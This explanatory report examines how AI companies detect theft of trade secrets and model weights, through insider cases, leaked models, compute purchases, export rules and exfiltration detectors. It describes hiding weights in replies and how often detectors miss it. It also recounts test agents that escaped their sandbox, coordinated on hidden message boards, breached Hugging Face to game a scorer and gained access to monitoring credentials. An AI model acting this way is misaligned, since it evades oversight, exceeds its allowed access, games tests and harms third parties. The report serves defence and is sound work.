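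Li's resignation was an obvious reason to look sooner and the kind of timing signal that CERT recommends using, but xAI seems not to have acted on it. A search on July 28 of just the previous week's logs would have covered the upload, and Li still had four days left to work. xAI acknowledges that it let him leave without further investigation because it trusted his signed statement.

xAI draws attention to the fact that Li copied the files on the day he received the second payment. This may help to explain his choice of date, but it would have been a poor alarm. Employees of successful start-ups often sell shares, and most of them use the money for houses rather than for an escape. A sale followed by a large upload and a resignation within three days is much more unusual.

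These are xAI's claims in a civil lawsuit, although the company says Li admitted the copying in writing. xAI later alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Source code, the instructions that programmers write, can be extremely valuable, but it doesn't include the weights. In its original complaint, xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets but doesn't say that Li took any.

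xAI had less success when it tried to infer wrongdoing from the timing of several departures. It also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. The judge dismissed that case in February 2026 because xAI had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself, and later dismissed an amended version, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. Colleagues often leave together for innocent reasons, such as a recruitment drive or a shared dislike of their boss. The rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct, so they don't settle what any individual employee copied. They do show how little a cluster of dates may prove by itself.

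### The recording device at OpenAI

The most recent case involves conversations instead of files. In October 2026 authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He is presumed innocent, and no court has found that he planted a device or stole anything.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. On or about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. On October 5, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and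 found a similar device with his wallet and identity card.

Prosecutors say that before September 28, Alfozan had repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. They also say cameras had recorded him near the conference room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. Neither of these earlier signals seems to have led to the discovery. OpenAI's staff found the object, and the footage then helped to connect it with a person.

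An alarm based on these signals would have had to be quite specific, because employees look up meeting rooms all the time and anyone who sits near the executives will often appear on the same camera. It would be rarer for someone to ask about a restricted room's calendar and then visit that room without having a meeting there. To notice this, a company would have to link its calendar searches to its camera or door records before it had a suspect.

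Alfozan's flight home was another possible warning. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after his arrest, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors used the booking to argue that the court should keep the case sealed until the arrest, so it added urgency when he was already a suspect. An employer normally can't see private flight bookings. If it could, it would also flag many employees who were visiting their parents or moving home, and they would rightly resent the suspicion.

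What anyone took is still in dispute. OpenAI says that no model weights, source code or customer data left the company. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that Alfozan's lawyer wrote in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. A judge then allowed his release on a $1 million bond.

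Prosecutors asked the court on November 25 to send him back to jail. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors now say investigators have found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with transcripts sorted by date and content. If that is true, the recording had probably been going on for longer than the two days before OpenAI found the first device, and that short delay would be a poor guide to how long the company had been losing information.

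### Which signals raised the alarm

In all three cases, investigators could put together a suspicious timeline once they had a suspect, but the companies had acted on few of those dates beforehand.

| Case | Timing signals that existed | What first led to discovery | Time from the first known act to its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (convicted of stealing trade secrets) | Uploads over a year; badge scans while he was abroad; resignation 18 days after questioning | For the December upload, Google's monitoring. For the earlier ones, news of his start-up | About 19 months |
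| Li (civil allegations) | Upload on the day of a share payment; resignation three days later | A routine review of logs | 17 days |
| Alfozan (criminal allegations) | Searches for rooms and calendars; visits near a restricted room; one-way flight | Staff found a recorder | About two days for the recorder; unclear for the recordings |

The logs in Li's case came closest to providing an early warning. But xAI describes a review of software that looks for data leaving the company, and doesn't say that the hour or date of the upload made it suspicious. In Ding's case, too, the destination of the December files was probably a stronger warning sign than their timing, because confidential files in a personal account are a problem whenever they are uploaded.

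Timing can still be useful. xAI could have used a resignation to decide whose logs to read first, and Google could have searched further back after finding an unexplained upload. Both checks take little work because they apply to a few people at a time and don't require anyone to define normal behavior for an entire workforce. But three cases are far too few to estimate how often this would work, and they include only insiders who were caught.

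### Known leaks of model weights

None of these cases involves a proven theft of weights. The two leaks that RAND counted by 2024 were both discovered because someone posted the model publicly.

Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta expected approved researchers to download the complete file. If 500 people had downloaded LLaMA that week and one had leaked it, that person's download could have looked the same as the other 499.

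The Mistral leak followed a similar route. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users noticed that it behaved much like a Mistral model, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file. Giving each customer a different watermark would identify the source of a leak far more directly than a list of download times.

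The person who leaked Miqu was also an insider, but worked for a Mistral customer, so Mistral couldn't monitor that person as it might its own staff. Only the customer had the badge records and knew who was about to resign. A developer that shares weights with partners therefore has to rely on their monitoring, or keep the weights on machines it controls and let partners use the model from there.

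No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a thief copied weights from its own systems, so there is no public case of timing exposing such a theft. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief who uses the weights privately would keep quiet, and a company that discovered the theft might not announce it.

Weights could still be easier to protect from insiders than the secrets in the court cases. Engineers copy source code and documents every day, but few people need to move a complete set of weights by hand. Suppose that automated systems handle routine transfers and staff make only ten manual copies a month. A company could require a second person to approve each manual copy, whatever the hour, and investigate any made without approval. The company would then need timing mainly to catch thefts that this rule misses, such as when an insider takes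 the file in small pieces or misuses a trusted automated transfer.

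## Do purchases or rentals of computing power show that a stolen model is in use?

A thief who keeps stolen weights private leaves the owner much less to find than whoever posted the LLaMA and Mistral files did, but still needs chips to run the model. A laboratory that has collected a model's replies also needs chips to train another model on those replies. A sudden purchase or rental of computing power might therefore reveal either kind of theft, even if the victim's own logs show no sign of it. Whether it would stand out depends on how many chips the thief needs.

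### Running stolen weights

Suppose the stolen model has a trillion parameters, which is another word for weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a typical server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes

One server could barely hold the weights, and the model also needs memory to keep track of each conversation. Two servers, or 16 chips, would leave plenty of room for both.

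Assuming a rough price of $400,000 per server, the thief could buy two servers for about $800,000. Renting 16 chips, at a roughly assumed $3 an hour each, would cost about $35,000 a month. Many university departments and medium-sized companies spend that much on computing.

### Training on collected replies

A laboratory that has run a distillation campaign usually has a model of its own already, and uses the replies to fine-tune it, meaning to give it some further training. A standard estimate of the work is

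operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so a model with a trillion parameters might have 100 billion active ones. With 10 billion tokens of collected text, the calculation gives

6 × 100 billion × 10 billion = 6 × 10²¹ operations

An H200 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them would finish in 15,000 seconds, or just over four hours. At $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $12,500.

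Ten billion tokens is a realistic amount, because the 13 million exchanges in the MiniMax campaign would contain about that many if each averaged 770 tokens. At the same length, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would take the 1,000 chips about two days.

The laboratory could also use fewer chips for longer. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model. Twenty servers would have enough memory, and their 160 chips would train on the 10 billion tokens in about 26 hours.

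This fine-tuning is a tiny job for a company that trains its own models. First training the same model on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text would have taken 2,000 times as many operations. A company with access to that much computing power could fit in the fine-tuning without buying or renting more.

### How a theft compares with the market

The chip orders that have attracted attention are far larger than the two servers a thief needs to run the stolen model. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $400,000 a server, $12 billion would buy 30,000 servers, 15,000 times as many as the thief needs. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, puts Nvidia's sales of less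 advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion in a single quarter. The thief's two servers would add about 0.03% to that.

Rentals are just as hard to pick out. Suppose a cloud provider rents out 100,000 chips, and its total daily usage usually differs from the forecast by 3 percent, or 72,000 chip-hours. The four-hour training job uses about 4,200 chip-hours, less than 6 percent of that usual difference.

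Some purchases don't appear under the real user's name. In February 2026, a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips, according to Just Security. Chinese laboratories have also carried training data to computing centres in South-East Asia. In either case, the sales record may show an unremarkable buyer in another country.

### When the demand would become visible

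The thief needs much more computing power if many people use the model. Running it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than in training, so suppose each performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If each user's requests and replies total 50,000 tokens a day, the two servers could handle at most about 14,000 users. A million users would need nearly 1,200 chips running day and night.

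Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, also takes a lot of computing power. If the thief trained the stolen model on a million problems, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate 640 billion tokens. Both generating them and training on them would take time.

| Use of the model | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
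| Private use by a research team | 16 | Continuous |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion collected tokens | 1,000 | 4 hours |
| The same fine-tuning on fewer chips | 160 | 26 hours |
| Running 10,000 AI agents at 50 tokens a second each | 1,000 | Continuous |
| Serving a million daily users | 1,200 | Continuous |
| Reinforcement learning with 64 million attempts | 1,000 | 26 days |

All these figures depend on the model's size and the software's efficiency, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even so, private use and simple fine-tuning need much less computing power than the other activities. A cloud provider would surely notice a new customer who wanted 1,000 chips for a month, but would have no particular reason to suspect theft.

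If a thief offered the model as a public service, its users would probably raise suspicion before chip demand did. Anyone could test the model, and some users might recognise it, as they did with the leaked Mistral model. Chip demand is therefore most useful for finding a thief who uses the model heavily but privately, for example to run thousands of agents.

### Who sees the orders

A cloud provider has the best view of a rental because it knows how many chips a customer uses and when, who pays, and how much data goes in and out. But it normally doesn't inspect the customer's files, so it may not be able to tell a stolen model from a legally downloaded one of the same size.

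Chip makers used to lose track of their chips once a cloud company had bought them, but Nvidia is changing this. Before it allocates chips to neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, it now asks for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a report in The Information. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also said it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where chips are, which helps against smuggling but doesn't reveal whose model weights they are running.

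Dates in Nvidia's sales records can also mislead. Demand still exceeds supply, so a delivery in April may mean only that the customer reached the front of the queue in April. The date of the customer's original request would be better evidence, but the customer could have made that request long before any theft.

### What US law requires

US export controls have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but until recently they mostly did not restrict rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, decided in 2009 that they did not cover computing power provided over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

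In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* explains that the rule would also have required providers and their foreign resellers to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have let the department bar particular people or countries from using US cloud services.

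The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

A different rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies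 on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s.

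Running the stolen model on 16 chips would use 2 percent of this allowance. Fine-tuning it on 160 chips would use 21 percent, and even fine-tuning on 750 chips, which would take less than six hours, would stay within the allowance. The rule could catch a Chinese laboratory that rents 1,000 chips for a month of reinforcement learning, but it would miss both smaller jobs.

That is not a flaw in the rule, which is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from certain countries. Its criteria don't include whether a model is stolen, and this control doesn't apply to a thief in France, for example. The rule even removes the export-control category for model weights, which came from an earlier rule that BIS never enforced.

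Congress may soon go further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) says the act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled technology. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

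By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that one covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, and another would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. None of the three is law yet.

### Warning signs for diverted chips

BIS has also told chip suppliers how to spot diversion, which means sending chips to a forbidden user or country after a seemingly legal sale. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives 11 warning signs, two of which directly concern timing:

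- The customer had never received advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the US restrictions began.
- The customer had received them before then, but its orders rose sharply afterwards.

Under the guidance, suppliers should also check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022. This makes sense because the restrictions gave smugglers a reason to set up new companies and find new routes. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and legitimate demand for AI chips soared. One would expect a jump in orders from almost any successful AI company after October 2022, so a jump is very weak evidence by itself.

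The other signs are more specific. A customer may order far more chips than an individual could use and have them sent to a private home, or a data centre may be unable to confirm that it has enough power and cooling to run them. A cloud company may be unable to confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. A legitimate boom in AI would produce few of these signs.

The guidance recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can power more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. The two servers that run the stolen model would draw about 20 kilowatts, one five-hundredth of that threshold.

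Unusual purchases or rentals of computing power can help to find diverted chips, but these are only loosely connected with stolen models. A smuggler's customer may use the chips to run a model that anyone can download for free, and someone who has stolen a model may rent chips legally under their own name.

### Should cloud providers check their customers?

Identity checks on customers are useful because a spike in demand reveals little on its own. Investigators can do almost nothing with the fact that "customer 48213" rented 160 chips for a day, but they have a good lead if they know that the customer is a month-old company whose director also paid for a group of banned Claude accounts. Verified identities also help after a theft, because police can ask who rented suitable chips during the relevant weeks.

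Governments also need such checks to enforce other measures. Just Security proposes banning US cloud providers from supplying computing power for AI training to laboratories that the government has blacklisted for distillation. A provider can obey the ban only if it knows who its customers are and who owns them.

For large rentals, checking ownership should add only a modest cost. A provider that rents out 1,000 chips for a month at $3 per chip-hour takes in about $2 million, and would normally want to know who owes it that much money. It seems reasonable to require the provider to check ownership at the same time.

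The 2024 proposal went much further. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, it would have covered many internet services that have little to do with training AI, such as services that look up web addresses. It included audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties. The costs of such rules fall heavily on small providers, and most of the customers they would have to check could not train a large model.

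Checks also work poorly against a determined thief. Just Security cites findings by the risk-intelligence company Kharon that blacklisted Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A company founded just after a blacklisting might look suspicious, but thousands of honest start-ups are also founded each month, and some rent chips straight away. Foreign providers may not follow US rules, and a thief who already owns enough chips doesn't need to buy or rent any.

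A computing provider could detect some stolen models by reading customers' files and comparing them with a fingerprint of the stolen weights. But many businesses would refuse to put trade secrets or medical records on a service that read their files, and a thief could alter the stolen file so that the fingerprint no longer matched.

Identity and ownership checks above some threshold, perhaps a few hundred chips, look worthwhile. They would cover the large, lasting rentals that a thief needs for heavy use, and leave most small customers alone. But they are unlikely to find someone running a stolen model on two servers.

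### When everyone buys at once

The release of a new model makes a thief's rentals harder to spot, just as it does a thief's sign-ups. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a trillion-parameter model for anyone to use. Each business that wants to try it needs two servers, as does a thief running a stolen model of the same size. If a cloud provider usually gets 20 new customers a week who want two servers, it might get 200 in the week after the release. Even if the provider knew that one of them was a thief, a customer picked at random would have only a 1 in 200 chance of being the thief.

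Rival laboratories may also rent more chips to catch up after a release. A laboratory that rents 1,000 chips one week after a competitor's launch could be training on replies stolen from the competitor's model, but it could equally be bringing forward its own next model. A new chip or a successful fundraising round would produce the same pattern.

New laws also cause rushes for computing power. The 90-day deadline in the November rule falls on February 17, 2027, so some data centres will probably drop Chinese customers or move them before then. Those customers will look for capacity elsewhere, and many will sign new contracts within the same few weeks. An analyst who didn't know about the deadline might mistake these contracts for a coordinated campaign.

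As with API traffic, the date of a ban is more useful to test against than the date of a release. If Anthropic quietly banned a group of accounts and a company linked to them by a payment card rented 160 chips two days later, the timing would justify asking the cloud provider to preserve its records, though it wouldn't prove that the company was training on Claude's replies.

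## Would the warning come early enough to stop the loss?

By the time a thief rents chips to run a stolen model, the copy already exists. To prevent the loss, the company must notice the theft while data is still leaving, and cut it off before the last of it has gone:

detection delay + response time < time the theft needs

The response time runs from the alarm until someone closes the connection or the accounts. An alarm raised within five minutes on a Saturday does little good if nobody reads it until Monday.

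### How long a copy takes

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits (one gigabit) a second, it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. Whether the company would notice in that time depends on its detectors. A simple way to model them is to assume a fixed chance, p, of catching the theft on each day it continues. The chance of catching it by day T is then

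1 − (1 − p)^T

because the company misses the theft with probability 1 − p each day and would have to miss it T times in a row. If p is 2 percent, the chance of detection is 45 percent after 30 days and 91 percent after 120.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, apply this model to an intruder who already controls a server that holds the weights and must send them out over the network. The theft fails if the company detects it before the copy is complete. T is the size of the file divided by the amount the intruder can send per day, so a smaller file shortens the window for detection. For one terabyte and a daily chance of 2 percent, the model gives these results:

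| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Chance of detection before the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 0.02% |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.2% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 17% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 85% |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | Almost 100% |

In this model, making a theft take twice as long helps about as much as doubling the daily chance of detection. If a thief can send 10 megabits a second, the company has a 17 percent chance of stopping the copy. It could raise that to 85 percent by improving its detectors until they have an 18 percent chance of catching the thief each day, or by cutting the outgoing speed to 1 megabit a second. Cutting the speed is probably easier, because a network device can enforce a limit without detecting a theft.

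Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification. A terabyte that leaves in 13 minutes is much more conspicuous than one that leaves over three months, so the table probably understates the chance of catching the fastest copies and overstates the chance of catching the slowest.

The formula also assumes an independent chance of detection each day, which is wrong if the company's detectors don't cover the route the thief uses. If there is a 50 percent chance that they don't, the chance of detection within 120 days is about 46 percent instead of 91 percent, and it never exceeds 50 percent however long the theft lasts.

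### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief greatly because text takes up little space. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, of 500 words each. That is about 30 kilobytes, so a million users would receive about 30 gigabytes a day. A single connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry 108,000 gigabytes a day.

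Suppose the company limits its outgoing data to 60 gigabytes a day, twice what its customers need. An intruder who used all the spare capacity would need 33 days to send a terabyte, which would take 13 minutes without the limit. But daily traffic would then be double its normal level, and somebody would probably notice. An intruder who took only 3 gigabytes a day would need about 11 months.

In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with proposing limits on the data leaving a data centre. Greenblatt calculated that the total data sent out during a model's lifetime might be only a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than the model. If the total were 100 times the model's size, an intruder who used 1 percent of it to smuggle out the model would need the model's whole lifetime to finish the copy.

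Karvonen suggests adding a filter that measures perplexity, or how poorly a small language model predicts a piece of text. Weights crudely disguised as text would have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences. The company could tolerate many false alarms. Even if it let through up to 100 megabytes of suspicious replies a day to avoid inconveniencing honest customers, two terabytes would take 20,000 days to leave. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that the filter would miss data that a capable intruder hid in natural-sounding text.

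The company has to limit the total data leaving the data centre, as well as the amount each server can send. An intruder who controls 10,000 servers can steal a one-terabyte file by sending a different 100 megabytes of it from each. *Verifying LLM Inference* uses a case like this as its example of a theft that finishes before any human can react.

Limits also work less well for services that send more than text. Half an hour of speech at 64 kilobits a second takes up about 14 megabytes, nearly 500 times as much as ten pages of writing. A million people each listening for half an hour a day would need about 14,400 gigabytes a day. If the company again allowed twice what its customers needed, an intruder could use the spare capacity to send a terabyte in under two hours.

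Very slow thefts may not be worth preventing at great expense. If a thief needs two years to copy a model, the developer will probably have replaced it several times by then. The copy would have much less commercial value, though it could still be dangerous if, for example, it had strong hacking abilities and no safeguards.

### Checking replies for hidden data

A company can't stop sending replies to its customers, so an intruder who controls the server could try to hide the model's weights in those replies. Two recent detectors look for this. Neither uses the time of day or the volume of traffic, but both detectors affect how long a theft would take.

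*Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checking whether the model would have written a given reply. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the computer derives this randomness from a starting number called a seed, so the same model should give almost the same reply to the same request and seed. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation and looks for tokens that differ. An intruder who hides data in a reply has to change some of the model's tokens, which would cause mismatches.

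Servers working normally also produce mismatches, because tiny rounding differences between computers occasionally change which token is chosen. The detector therefore estimates how likely each token was under normal operation. Checking a finished reply is typically three to ten times faster than writing one, because the trusted server can process all the reply's tokens at once.

An intruder can hide only a little data in each reply without triggering this detector. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that less than 0.5 percent of the information in the replies could be used this way. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the company's other defences had a 2 percent chance of catching the intruder each day, the extra time would raise the chance of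 catching the intruder before the theft was complete from 2 to 98 percent.

The paper is less clear about how often the detector would flag an honest server. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, but its introduction gives 0.01 percent. For a service that generates billions of tokens a day, this hundredfold difference could determine whether the detector is usable.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the same detector with a simple rule that raised the alarm at the first token the detector classed as dangerous. In the easier of their two settings, it missed every simulated theft and gave a false alarm on every honest stream of replies. This may be an unfair test of the detector, because its designers hadn't specified how to combine evidence from many tokens.

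Their own detector looks for mismatches that rounding doesn't easily explain and adds up the evidence across whole replies with their anytime-valid betting test. They tested it on 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each model and setting. The intruder didn't know the seeds in the easier setting, but in the harder one it did and could make its changes look more like rounding differences.

| Model | Easier setting: median replies before the alarm | Harder setting: thefts detected at the slowest leak tested | Harder setting: thefts detected at the fastest leak tested |
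|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% |

In the easier setting, the detector caught the intruder in every stream. The replies averaged between about 200 and 450 tokens, so the intruder would typically have sent fewer than 100 bytes of hidden data before the alarm. Even if the company checked only one reply in 1,000, the loss would be under 100 kilobytes, a negligible part of a terabyte. No honest stream set off an alarm in either setting, but the researchers created the streams by resampling recorded replies, which made them less varied than real traffic.

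In the harder setting, the detector did poorly on two of the four models. These two produced more mismatches in honest use, which made it easier for the intruder to hide. Both use only some of their weights for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

A leak that escapes detection may still be too slow to matter. At the fastest undetected rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intruder hid about 0.03 bits in each token. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take more than 260 trillion tokens, or about nine months of replies from a service that generated a trillion tokens a day. But the intruder could send a 128-bit encryption key in about 15 replies. This kind of detector is therefore much better at protecting weights than small secrets.

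Both detectors also watch only one exit. They would not notice someone copying a backup or walking out with a hard drive.

### What a late alarm can still save

In a distillation campaign, each exchange adds to the loss, so acting on even a late warning prevents some of it. In the first count of Alibaba's campaign, there were an average of 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. Anthropic would have prevented 22.4 million of those exchanges, or 78 percent, by stopping the campaign after ten days, and 3.2 million by stopping it after 40 days.

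If a thief spends the same 45 days copying a file of weights at a steady speed, they will have 89 percent of it after 40 days. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one, so an alarm at that point would save most of the model's value. An alarm on day 46 would save none of it, because the company can't recall a finished copy. In practice, an alarm shortly before the copy is finished might also come too late, since a thief with enough chips might be able to repair a copy that lacks only a few percent of the file.

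An early alarm matters for distillation too, because the first million examples usually teach a model more than the tenth million. If, for illustration, the benefit grew with the square root of the number of exchanges, then after ten days of Alibaba's campaign the thief would have 22 percent of the exchanges but 47 percent of the benefit. Bans within two hours, like some that Anthropic reported in October, are therefore more valuable than one would expect from the number of exchanges they prevent, provided that the thief can't continue from other accounts.

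Unauthorised use is the easiest loss to limit, because it stops when the company closes the account.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

An early warning can stop a loss only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Nobody is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights in this incident, but OpenAI has published detailed dates for its warnings and the breach, so we can see how much time the company had.

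The models were working as agents that could use software tools and take many steps without human direction. They were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some of their tasks appeared impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

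The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They left messages there for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. The breach of Hugging Face began on July 11. OpenAI gives the following dates for the main warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response | Time from the start of the breach |
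|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled a later incident did not know about the message board | About six weeks before |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a rapid series of attempts to find open network connections | Staff traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue | 14 days before |
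| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory under heavy use by the agents | Staff found a serious break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 | 6 days before |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Staff began stopping the test and investigated | 8 days after |

The port sweep and the heavy use of Artifactory both occurred at unusual rates, so this kind of signal did provide a warning two weeks before the breach. Detection came early enough to stop the loss, but the response failed.

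The decision on June 27 is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test. A port sweep on an accountant's computer would be alarming, but the test gave staff an innocent explanation for this one. They were right that the sweep came from the test, but the agents were also using Artifactory to move through OpenAI's network, which should have been a reason to stop them.

The warnings would have seemed more serious if considered together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They closed the route to the internet that they had found and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had found another and set up a new message board.

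OpenAI may have had other chances to prevent the breach. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

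Some evidence predates the first warning in the table. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used two compromised Hugging Face accounts to send strangely formatted files to the site's servers as early as May 13. Researchers who reviewed this activity thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no evidence that they succeeded in May. An independent researcher uncovered the files only after the July breach, so they help reconstruct events but gave nobody a warning.

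The agents moved quickly once they could cooperate again. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 had joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 eventually used it, and about 700 took part in the attack. On Saturday, July 11, the agents first stole secrets from a Hugging Face server and, less than 12 hours later, ran their first command on one. A team that worked only on weekdays would have missed both.

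Hugging Face noticed sooner than OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to earlier that week, which puts it about two to five days after the breach began. The company used a language model to sort through its security alerts and found the break-in from a combination of several signals, rather than any single one. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

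Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. A company that expects to need AI in an emergency should test beforehand whether the model will process such requests.

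The delay at OpenAI gave the agents time to get further into the company's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with that kind of access might be able to interfere with the monitoring, so the daily chance of detection could fall as a theft continues, contrary to the simple model.

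OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and says the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the system better at recognising this behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim doesn't show that it would catch a different kind of attack. The alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the test, and OpenAI had already had a warning 14 days before the breach.

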